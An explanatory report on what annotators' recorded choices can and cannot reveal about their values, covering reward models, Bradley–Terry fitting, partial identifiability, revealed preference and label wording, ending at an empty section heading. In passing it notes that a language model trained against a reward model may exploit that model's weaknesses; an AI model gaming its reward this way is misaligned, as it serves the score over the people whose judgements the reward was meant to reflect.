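# Inferring annotators' values from their recorded choices: what can and cannot be identified

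## How annotators' choices become a model of values

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called annotators, to judge, rate and compare items such as two answers from a chatbot or a post that may break a website's rules. Each decision an annotator records is a label. Developers fit machine-learning models to large collections of labels to predict what an annotator would decide about an item that nobody has judged. Developers and researchers often describe the fitted model as a model of human preferences or values. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have all faced some form of the question of whether that description is right. They share the difficulty that people with quite different values can make the same choices, so a model that predicts the choices very well may still not identify the values behind them.

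### From one label to a trained language model

Labels are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method made famous by ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

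*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a single label from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One answer, from an older model called Flan-T5-XXL, is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that political positions can change and advice to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer go into training. The preferred answer was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not show which of these differences mattered to the annotator.

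Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. Lambert describes forms with a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint, so annotators who saw no difference still had to choose a side. Developers commonly discard the strength of each preference before training and keep only which answer won, so a slight preference or a forced choice counts as much as a strong preference. Lambert also points out that the winning answer isn't necessarily correct, because annotators only compare it with the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

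Developers train a reward model on these picks. A reward function is any rule that gives each option a number to represent what someone values, and a reward model is a machine-learning model trained on labels to output such numbers. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its final output layer with a small one that produces a single score. The language model condenses the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a labelled pair. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the annotator picks the first, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the recorded picks more probable. No one supplies correct scores for the answers,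 so the model learns whatever scores help to predict the picks.

Once fitted, the reward model scores answers in place of the annotators. An optimisation algorithm changes the language model to raise the average score of its answers. The algorithm also penalises the language model for moving too far from where it started, because without the penalty it may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Developers can also use the scores after training. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe systems that generate several candidate answers and filter out the low-scoring ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. It keeps the same assumption about how annotators choose, and the reward is still implicit in the probabilities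 that the language model gives to its answers.

Other models also depend on labels. Content-moderation classifiers predict whether an annotator would call a post hateful or acceptable, and moral-judgement predictors predict annotators' verdicts on described conduct. Automated judges are language models that grade other models' answers. Some are trained on human comparisons, while others only follow a written prompt. Human preference data are expensive, and Lambert reports that many new projects skip them and use feedback from AI systems or somebody else's reward model. This makes the link between the finished product and the people whose judgements it supposedly reflects less direct.

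All of these differ from a model that predicts whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct, even though such a model can have nearly the same architecture as a reward model. A checker can settle what the label means for a mathematics solution, but not what an annotator meant by "better".

### Labelling as inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In both, a state is the situation someone faces, an action is what they do in it, and a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who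 asked in 1964 whether one can work out what a controller is minimising by watching it act optimally, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to recover utility functions from decisions.

Most research in the field studies long sequences of actions, such as driving a car through traffic. Labelling is the one-step case. The state is the prompt and the pair shown, the action is the label, and nothing the annotator does affects which pair comes next. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) makes a similar distinction between preference elicitation, which typically concerns single decisions, and inverse reinforcement learning, which covers many steps.

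Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover both. A person picks an option c from a set C, and the probability of each pick grows exponentially with its reward r:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

The number β is how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. When someone demonstrates a task, C contains everything they could have done instead, which the observer has to guess. Comparisons between two answers are easier in this respect, because C is just those two answers and the observer knows exactly what the annotator turned down.

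RLHF contains another one-step problem that could be confused with the annotator's. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu et al., 2023) treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action, which describes the language model's decision about what to write. In the annotator's decision, the state includes both finished answers and the action is a click. We could learn about the annotator's values from this decision, not from the language model's.

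Suppose an annotator compares many pairs of answers to factual questions. Each pair has a confident wrong answer and a plain correct one. For a question about the capital of Australia, for instance, one answer confidently explains why it is Sydney and the other replies "Canberra". The annotator picks the confident wrong answer 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the confident answers higher and predicts that the annotator will pick them 70% of the time. Its behavioural fit, meaning how closely its predictions match annotators' labels, is close to the best possible.

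Sun and van der Schaar distinguish imitation learning, which copies behaviour directly, from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would produce the behaviour. They class both RLHF and DPO as inverse reinforcement learning. The two approaches are very similar when each choice is a single step. The same fitted scores yield the 70% prediction, which is imitation, and the ranking of confident answers above correct ones, which is a claim about reward. Excellent predictions are evidence that the imitation is accurate, but the claim about reward needs a separate argument.

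### Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

Stuart Russell described the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour at the start of the field, in the abstract *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Cao and colleagues credit him with observing that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set is large, which Ng and Russell called "degeneracy".

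The simplest reward function that fits the observed behaviour is zero everywhere. It makes no action better than any other, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, which is fair, but the behaviour does not rule them out. Any other constant reward fits equally well. So does a reward that gives a positive number to whatever the person did and zero to everything else, which merely restates the behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the candidate that makes the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives. This is a sensible tie-breaker and easy to compute, but it adds no evidence, because the behaviour is just as optimal under the rejected candidates.

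The zero reward matters for the annotator who picks the wrong answer 70% of the time. If the annotator always picks the option with the higher reward, and the gap in reward is the same in every such pair, a 70–30 split is possible only when the two options are worth exactly the same. The labels then imply that the annotator is indifferent between confident error and plain truth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's) equal the difference in reward. The same labels then imply that the confident error is worth about 0.85 more than the truth, and the zero reward is ruled out because it predicts an even split. The two conclusions differ because they rest on different annotator models, where an annotator model is the assumed rule by which an annotator's values, knowledge and errors produce labels.

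A noisy annotator model rules out the least plausible candidates but still leaves more than one. Cao and colleagues proved this for sequential problems and explain it by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one, so even perfect knowledge of the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts, and n unknowns remain undetermined. An annotator choosing between two options has two actions, so there are two unknown rewards but only one observed proportion.

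Statisticians call something identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) formalises this by treating a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the data the source would generate in the limit. If f(R₁) = f(R₂) for two different reward functions, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them.

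This is a different problem from having too few labels. An annotator who picks the confident answer in seven pairs out of ten might have a long-run rate anywhere between roughly 40% and 90%. After ten thousand pairs with the same proportion, the plausible range shrinks to between 69% and 71%. But every combination of reward function and annotator model that predicts 70% still fits the data after ten thousand pairs, and would after ten billion. A developer who responds to doubts about the annotator's values by buying more comparisons of the same kind will only get a more precise estimate of the rate.

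Skalse and colleagues write g for whatever the user wants to compute from the reward, and the ambiguity is tolerable if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). Someone who only wants to predict further labels on the same kind of pair can use any of the remaining candidates, because they all make the same predictions. The choice between them matters when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that patterns in people's behaviour shift when policy does, so a forecaster needs to know what people are pursuing as well as what they have done. Training a language model on a reward model is such a change of circumstances, since it can lead the language model to write answers unlike any that the annotators compared.

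### Labels, preferences and endorsed values

So far this report has used "the annotator's values" loosely. A fitted model might capture the label, the preference behind it, or the value the annotator would endorse, and these can differ.

A label records what an annotator chose, including choices that came from slips or habits. Researchers can easily check whether a model captures these choices by holding back some labels, predicting them and counting the errors.

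An annotator has a preference if they favour one answer over the other when they choose. A label can be recorded without a preference, for example when an indifferent annotator has to pick a winner because the form has no tie option. A label can also reflect someone else's priorities, because companies that buy labels agree detailed instructions with their suppliers, including instructions for corner cases. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowd-workers follow those instructions or their own values. To the extent that they follow the instructions, a reward model fitted to their labels partly models those instructions.

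Endorsed values are the standards an annotator would stand by after being informed and reflecting. An annotator who chose a confident wrong answer about Australia's capital might disown that choice on learning that the capital is Canberra, or might still think the answer read better. The 70% rate is compatible with either reaction, since the annotator may not have known the right answer or may simply like assurance, and the labels were complete before anyone could have asked. "This annotator picks confident wrong answers 70% of the time" therefore describes the data, while "this annotator prefers confident answers" is an inference that needs an annotator model. The comparisons alone offer very little support for the claim that "this annotator values confidence above truth".

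Training can still act on the last of these. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and is trained on the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model infers from the annotator choosing the confident wrong answer 70% of the time. If the optimiser fully solves the usual penalised objective, the trained model's odds of giving the confident wrong answer are 7/3 raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When τ is 1, the model reproduces the annotator's odds of seven to three. When τ is 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to one, so the model almost never gives the correct answer, even though the annotator chose it three times in ten.

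## Deciding what the model is meant to recover

A developer can build a useful model from labels without settling what the annotators value. For example, a website with a backlog of reported posts may only want a model that sorts them as its moderators would. The target is then the label itself, and accurate predictions of held-back labels are all the evidence the website needs, at least while new posts resemble old ones. The website can check whether the label is its target by imagining that a moderator clicked the wrong button. If it would rather the model predict the decision the moderator meant to make than the mistaken click, its target is the intended decision, although the difference may be too small to matter for routine posts.

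The label most directly reflects the annotator's preference at the moment of choosing. Recovering that preference is enough when there is nothing more to learn about the options. For example, if a chatbot can tell one of two jokes, the better joke for an annotator is the one they find funnier.

An annotator comparing two answers about Australia's capital does have a fact to find out. People ask a chatbot such questions because they want to know the answer, so the developer probably wants the choice the annotator would make if they knew that the capital is Canberra. The same goes for medical advice or computer code, where an annotator can easily prefer an answer because they are mistaken about a fact.

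The judgement someone would endorse after reflection depends on which of their inclinations they want to act on, as well as on what they know. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) points out that most smokers want to quit, and few of them can be short of facts about smoking. It also describes Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. A developer needs to recover this reflective judgement for a product that will shape people's habits or act for them over a long period, but it is the hardest of the four targets to observe.

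### The case for stopping at the choice

Some economists would say that there is nothing behind a choice for a developer to find. Early economists explained decisions by the pleasure that people expected from them, but had no accurate way to measure pleasure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice instead, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. In the simplest version of this approach, called revealed preference, someone ranks A at least as high as B if they choose A from some set that also contains B.

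The approach does require choices to be consistent. If someone chooses A when B is available, they must never choose B and reject A from another set that contains both. Economists call this the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a person's choices from every possible set of options obey it, there is a ranking that reproduces all of them, and the ranking is simply a compact description of those choices. In his Nobel lecture (1970), Samuelson compared such descriptions with physics. A ball rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain quantity, and this description helps physicists predict the ball's path, but nobody thinks the ball deliberates. If a reward model is a description of this kind, there is no further question of whether it has found the annotator's real values.

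This is attractive because anyone can inspect a record of choices, whereas a developer who claims to know better than the annotators what they want needs good grounds for the claim. Asking the annotators may not provide those grounds because, as Morewedge and colleagues note, people often know which option they like without knowing how they came to like it.

People often seem to choose against their preferences, which would be impossible if preference were just choice. Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people may act on rules as well as preferences. He considered two prisoners who would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did. Both stay silent because each follows a rule against letting the other down. An observer who defined preference by choice would conclude that they care about each other's sentences, though perhaps neither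 does.

Beliefs cause a similar problem. An annotator who wants the correct answer and believes that Sydney is the capital will choose "Sydney". If their preference is whatever they chose, they prefer a falsehood, when they were only mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general form of this argument, that complex choices depend on the results people expect as well as on how they value those results. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the view that preferences are real phenomena that explain behaviour, comparable to electrons in physics. Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, and some philosophers now think that the right treatment of preferences depends on what an investigator wants to explain. This seems right for labels too. The website with the backlog can ignore why its moderators made their decisions, but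 a developer who uses annotators' choices to train a chatbot to answer new questions needs to know whether a choice came from a taste or a mistake.

### Respecting choices that conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the guide to what is good for someone but drop the requirement that choices be consistent. They describe each choice situation by the set of options X and an "ancillary condition" d. The ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options or the salience of a default, that may affect the choice but that an outsider should not count when judging the options. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. P* does not rank two options when the person's choices between them conflict.

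If an annotator picks the confident wrong answer 70% of the time, P* does not rank the two kinds of answer, because the annotator chooses each in some of the pairs. The Bradley–Terry model ranks the confident answer higher. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles and that no criterion can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow an analyst to discard some choices. Suppose someone picks x when they hear the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we will give more weight to the choice of x, because the person may not have been able to read the written part. Bernheim and Rangel call a situation suspect when there is evidence that the person failed to process available information. They define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that the person's choices in other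 situations contradict. American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic are making a mistake, since they know where the traffic comes from and avoid it when they are paying attention.

A developer could apply this to labels. Suppose the annotation form links to a reference page, and the developer can see from a log that the annotator never opened it before choosing "Sydney". If the annotator chooses "Canberra" in similar pairs after reading the page, the developer has grounds to discard the earlier label. This is a practical way to approximate the judgement under full information from choices the annotator actually made.

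The method helps less with reflection. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who would choose y a day ahead but chooses x when the moment comes. One could call the earlier choice wiser because temptation is further away, or the later one wiser because people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. No information is missing in either case. Letting the person decide which choice should count doesn't help much, because that decision is also a choice made at a particular time, and one can ask whether it should count too.

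### What an annotator would endorse

Philosophers have tried to specify more closely which judgements deserve authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's definition of "ideally considered preferences", the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Ideal-adviser accounts, of which Peter Railton's is probably the best known, are instead based on what the informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. This version suits annotation better, because a fully informed annotator already knows the capital of Australia and has no use for either answer, but could still say which one they would want to receive if they didn't know.

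The most obvious difficulty with either version is that the judgement is counterfactual, since no real annotator is fully informed and perfectly calm. According to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to work out ideally considered preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. A developer can only approximate them, for instance by giving annotators more time or a counterargument, and then has to decide which approximation is good enough.

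That decision may affect the answer, because the values an annotator ends up with can depend on how the reflection goes. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The participants reported greater well-being, and used Facebook 22% less afterwards. The break may have let them act on a standard they already held, or it may have given them a new one. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that something like the second was normal. On his view, reasons have no set weights until we assign them in the course of deciding. If he is right, two equally careful periods of reflection could leave the same annotator with different values, and neither set would have existed beforehand for a model to recover.

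There may also be no single answer. The encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds of incomplete preferences: those that are incomplete only because someone hasn't thought enough, those that could be completed in several ways, and those that can't be completed. Someone may never be able to say, for example, whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. An annotator could be equally unable to compare a blunt answer to a frightened patient with a gentler but vaguer one, but a reward model will still produce a number for each.

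Endorsement can still be a useful target if the question is narrower. For example, a developer can check whether annotators would withdraw a label after seeing a particular fact or objection. Calling the fitted scores "what people would want on reflection" would be harder to justify, because no one has specified what the reflection involves.

### The inversion problem

Developers often have one of these deeper targets in mind but fit the label anyway. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) call this mismatch an inversion problem. It arises when the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not measure, so someone has to work backwards from behaviour to the state that produced it.

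Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what you eat and orders more of it. It reliably restocks milk and introduces you to foods you turn out to like. But you can't resist Doritos. Before you had the pantry, you kept only a few small bags in the house, as a compromise between wanting to eat them and wanting your clothes to fit. The pantry detects that you eat every bag and orders larger ones, so you eat more than you want to. Its forecasts of what you will eat may be excellent, but the manufacturer promised that it would learn your preferences, by which Kleinberg and colleagues mean roughly what you would choose if you chose deliberately.

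The pantry is fictional, but the same researchers describe an audit of Facebook that found something similar. The news feed, which ranks posts by predicted engagement, ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors allowed for how interested users were in the content. Yet users told the auditors they valued posts from both groups about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that quick, automatic choices caused the bias. This explanation is more convincing because time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment.

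Their other main example is a model that reads X-rays. Developers rarely have a physical measurement of what is wrong with the patient, and even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's opinion, so they train the model to predict what a radiologist said. But they want the model to capture the radiologist's expertise, which can differ from what the radiologist said. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A radiologist who has just seen several healthy scans may also feel that an abnormal one is due. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no model automating medical judgements that corrects for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the doctor had been working.

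More scans would not fix this. Suppose radiologists miss 8% of fractures when fresh and 10% when tired, and half the training scans were read in each condition. A model that reproduces their readings will miss 9%, however many scans the developer adds. Recording the time of each reading would let the developer separate the two rates, but the developer would have a reason to prefer the fresh readings only by assuming that tiredness causes errors. Even then, the model would miss the fractures that fresh radiologists miss.

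Kleinberg and colleagues compare the task to sonar. A submarine commander measures how long a sound takes to return in order to work out how far away an object is. If the echo takes two seconds and sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away. If the speed is really 1,450 metres per second, the object is 1,450 metres away. Sending more pulses makes the timing more precise but doesn't reveal the speed, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. The annotator model corresponds to the speed of sound. Physicists have measured that speed, but Kleinberg and colleagues admit that psychologists mostly know the direction of a bias and not its size. They still think partial corrections are worthwhile, and a pantry that only treated the Doritos as doubtful evidence of what its owner wants would be an improvement.

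### How the question changes the label

Developers also influence the labels through the question they ask. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) discusses a distinction that Röttger and colleagues made in 2022 between two ways of instructing annotators. A developer may want annotators' own, varied beliefs about what counts as hateful, or may want everyone to apply a single standard, such as a platform's content guidelines. In the latter case, a conscientious annotator who finds a joke harmless will still mark it as a violation if the guidelines prohibit it. Like Sen's prisoners, the annotator acts as if they held a value they may not hold. Close agreement between annotators is then evidence that the guidelines are clear, but little evidence that the annotators share any values.

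A model fitted to such labels learns the guidelines as people apply them, which may differ from the guidelines as written. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, while the zone umpires call is shorter, wider and roughly oval. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval, so a league that wants the rectangle would do better to measure where the ball went.

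Balagopalan and colleagues found that the wording matters even when the rule stays the same. They wrote four simple codes for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and forum comments. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. They selected 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 workers in all on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

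One group of workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any feature. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item. If applying a rule only requires spotting features, the two procedures should give the same result.

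The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. The workers who only described features gave such answers more often in all four settings. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. It was significant for 63% of the more contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest.

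Combining three answers could account for some of the gap. Someone who wrongly reports each absent feature 10% of the time, independently, will report at least one of three absent features 27% of the time. But workers who only described features were also more likely to report the individual feature in 11 of the 12 cases, which combining answers can't explain. Missing context doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as judging whether clothes would suit an office or school, and these labels still differed from the direct judgements. Asking about the violation before or after the features also made no significant difference.

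The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether someone broke a rule, because a false accusation does more harm than a wrong description. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it directly. The size of the gap may also not carry over to real moderation, because the workers judged invented rules with no consequences for anyone, and the researchers had chosen items in which at least one feature was arguably present.

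The gap carried over to models. Those trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate at predicting direct judgements of violation and more likely to predict violations where people found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the researchers corrupted 20–40% of the training labels or discarded 50–95% of the data. For comments, switching a small language model to labels from direct judgements raised its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels raised it by only 2.1. The results for comments varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

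Which labels are better depends on the use. Someone counting the large dogs in a city needs descriptions, and a landlord enforcing a pet code needs judgements of whether a dog violates it. Nobody asked the workers whether they would mind living next door to a large dog, so neither set of labels shows that.

### Writing the target down

Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that people who produce datasets publish the exact questions they put to annotators and state which kinds of judgement the data suit. Anyone who uses a model to judge violations should test it on direct judgements from the setting where it will operate. A developer can go a little further and write down the target before fitting anything, including what would count as a mistake in the labels. For the questions about capitals, the statement might read:

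> The model should predict which of two answers to a factual question our annotators would choose after reading a source that settles the question. We collected the existing labels by asking annotators "Which answer is better?" without showing them a source. We will treat a label as a mistake if the annotator reverses it after reading the source, and will measure how often this happens on 500 pairs before fitting the model. If annotators still disagree about tone or length after reading the source, we will report the disagreement and not pick a winner. We will not use the model's scores for moral or political questions.

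The second sentence shows where the question annotators answered differs from the one the developer cares about. If annotators reverse a large share of the 500 labels, the developer learns that accurately predicting the remaining labels would be the wrong goal and can change the question before paying for more labels.

The website with the backlog may only need to specify that the model should predict what a trained moderator would decide under the current guidelines. This target implies nothing about the moderators' values. When the website changes its guidelines, the target changes too, and the old labels may no longer be good evidence of what a moderator should decide.

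## What perfect comparison data determine

Suppose a developer wants to recover one annotator's preferences from ideal data. The annotator's preferences never change, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and they will label any pair of answers as many times as the developer likes. Real annotators don't behave like this, and those who err systematically create further problems. But a real dataset of the same kind can't determine anything that this ideal one leaves undetermined.

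### From rewards to choices and back

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 gave each player in a tournament a positive number for their playing strength. A player's probability of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, so a player three times as strong as their opponent has a three in four chance of winning. Bradley and Terry formalised the model in 1952. In the version developers use, the reward is the logarithm of the strength.

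Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what has to be true for this formula to describe people choosing between answers. Each answer has a fixed reward r. When the annotator looks at an answer, they perceive its reward with a random error e, and they pick whichever answer seems better at that moment. So they pick A over B when

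r(A) + e(A) > r(B) + e(B), or equivalently e(B) − e(A) < r(A) − r(B).

If the errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. At the standard scale, the probability that this difference falls below a number t is 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Putting in t = r(A) − r(B) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

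Rearranging this shows that the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward. Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to differences between randomly chosen annotators, but note that the same formula follows if the randomness is in each comparison, as it must be when there is only one annotator. The Gumbel distribution is mostly a convenience. Gaussian errors give a slightly different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

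The developer sees the choices and has to work back to the rewards. They start with guesses, written r̂, and give each label a penalty, called the loss. If the annotator chose w and rejected l, the loss is

−log P̂(w over l) = log(1 + exp(−(r̂(w) − r̂(l)))),

which is small when the guessed rewards made the actual choice likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome.

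If the annotator picks A over B with probability p and the model predicts q, the average loss over many labels is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals p. With unlimited labels, the best-fitting model therefore reproduces the annotator's choice probabilities exactly. Its loss is still above zero if the annotator's choices vary. For example, if the annotator picks A 73.1% of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of about 0.58, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%.

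### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose the annotator compares three answers to a prompt and, in the long run, picks A over B with probability 0.731, B over C with probability 0.881 and A over C with probability 0.953. The log-odds are 1, 2 and 3. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 reproduce all three probabilities, but so do others:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Scale of the errors | A over B | B over C | A over C |
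|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| 103, 102, 100 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.953 |

Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the formula's result, because the formula only contains differences. As Fang and colleagues explain, statisticians usually fix the rewards by convention, for instance by making them add up to zero or by giving one chosen item a reward of zero. A negative reward therefore doesn't mean that the annotator thinks an answer is bad. Under the first convention, C gets −1.67, and it would get a negative reward even if all three answers were superb.

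Doubling both the rewards and the scale of the errors also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend on the reward difference divided by that scale. An annotator with strong preferences and erratic judgement can have the same choice probabilities as one with mild preferences and steady judgement. Developers normally set the scale to 1, so they measure reward relative to the size of the annotator's errors.

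The labels do rule out rewards of 3, 1 and 0, which have the right order but the wrong gaps. Different labels could have ruled out every set of rewards. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for rewards to fit, which is that the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The example meets this condition, since going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. If the annotator had picked A over C only 90% of the time, the log-odds would have been 2.2 instead of 3, and no rewards would have fitted. An annotator with circular preferences, who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would violate the condition by more.

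This test is quite demanding when there are many items. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, and the model has to reproduce the choice probability for every pair using only 99 free reward differences. Passing shows that some set of rewards could have produced the choices, but not that those rewards are what the annotator cares about, since choices made from a consistent habit of favouring short or familiar-looking answers would pass too.

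The inferred ratio of the reward gaps depends on the assumed error distribution. With Gaussian errors, the probabilities for A over B and B over C imply gaps in the ratio 1 to 1.9 instead of 1 to 2, and a probability of 0.964 instead of 0.953 for A over C. Unlimited labels would reveal this difference, but a few hundred per pair would not do so reliably. If we assume only that the choice probability rises with the reward gap, we can infer from the three probabilities only that B and C are further apart than A and B.

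### What the noise reveals

An annotator who made no errors would be less informative. They would always pick A over B, B over C and A over C, which would reveal the order of their preferences but not how much more they value one option than another. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for sequences of actions, and stress that inferring the size of these differences depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on seeing each pair many times.

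The order of the rewards is enough to choose the best answer, but it may not be enough when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a system can deliver B for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of A and C. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, B is better, because it is worth 2 and the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. If the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, the gamble is better. A noiseless annotator comparing A, B and C would make the same choices in both cases, so those choices could not determine which option is better. The ambiguity that remains in the ideal case is harmless here, because adding 100 to every reward or doubling them all would not change which option is better.

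Real datasets are closer to the noiseless case than they seem, because annotators usually judge each pair only once. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank*, a single choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. Someone may pick apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. The reward model still assigns a specific size to each gap in reward by generalising from other comparisons.

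### Which answers the comparisons connect

Suppose the annotator also compares two more answers to the same prompt, D and E, but only with each other. The labels determine the gap between D and E, but D could still be better than A or worse than C. Fang and colleagues describe the comparisons as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two that someone has compared. The rewards are determined up to a single constant only if a path of lines joins every item to every other. Here the graph has two separate pieces, each with its own free constant.

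One more pair would be enough to join them, provided the annotator labelled the pair often enough. If the annotator compared C with D, the developer could work out the gap between A and E by adding up the gaps along the path.

With a finite number of labels, the data must meet a stricter condition, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. If A has won every comparison so far, the loss keeps falling as A's score rises, so no finite score is the best fit. The ideal annotator will eventually choose another item over A, because even C beats A in about one of every 21 comparisons. Developers with fewer labels often add a penalty for extreme scores, which partly determines how far ahead A appears to be.

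Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes easily satisfy these conditions. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, where each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, by contrast, a dataset with N answers typically has N/2 comparisons, because each answer appears once, alongside one alternative. The graph of these comparisons is a large collection of separate pairs.

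A reward model can score all of these answers only because it computes each score from a numerical summary of the text, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for similar answers elsewhere. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way converges to the true reward differences as labels accumulate, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with the summary and some technical conditions hold. The smoothness assumption links pairs that no comparison connects. If two answers have nearly identical summaries but the annotator would value them very differently, the model will have trouble giving them different scores.

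### Adding a second prompt

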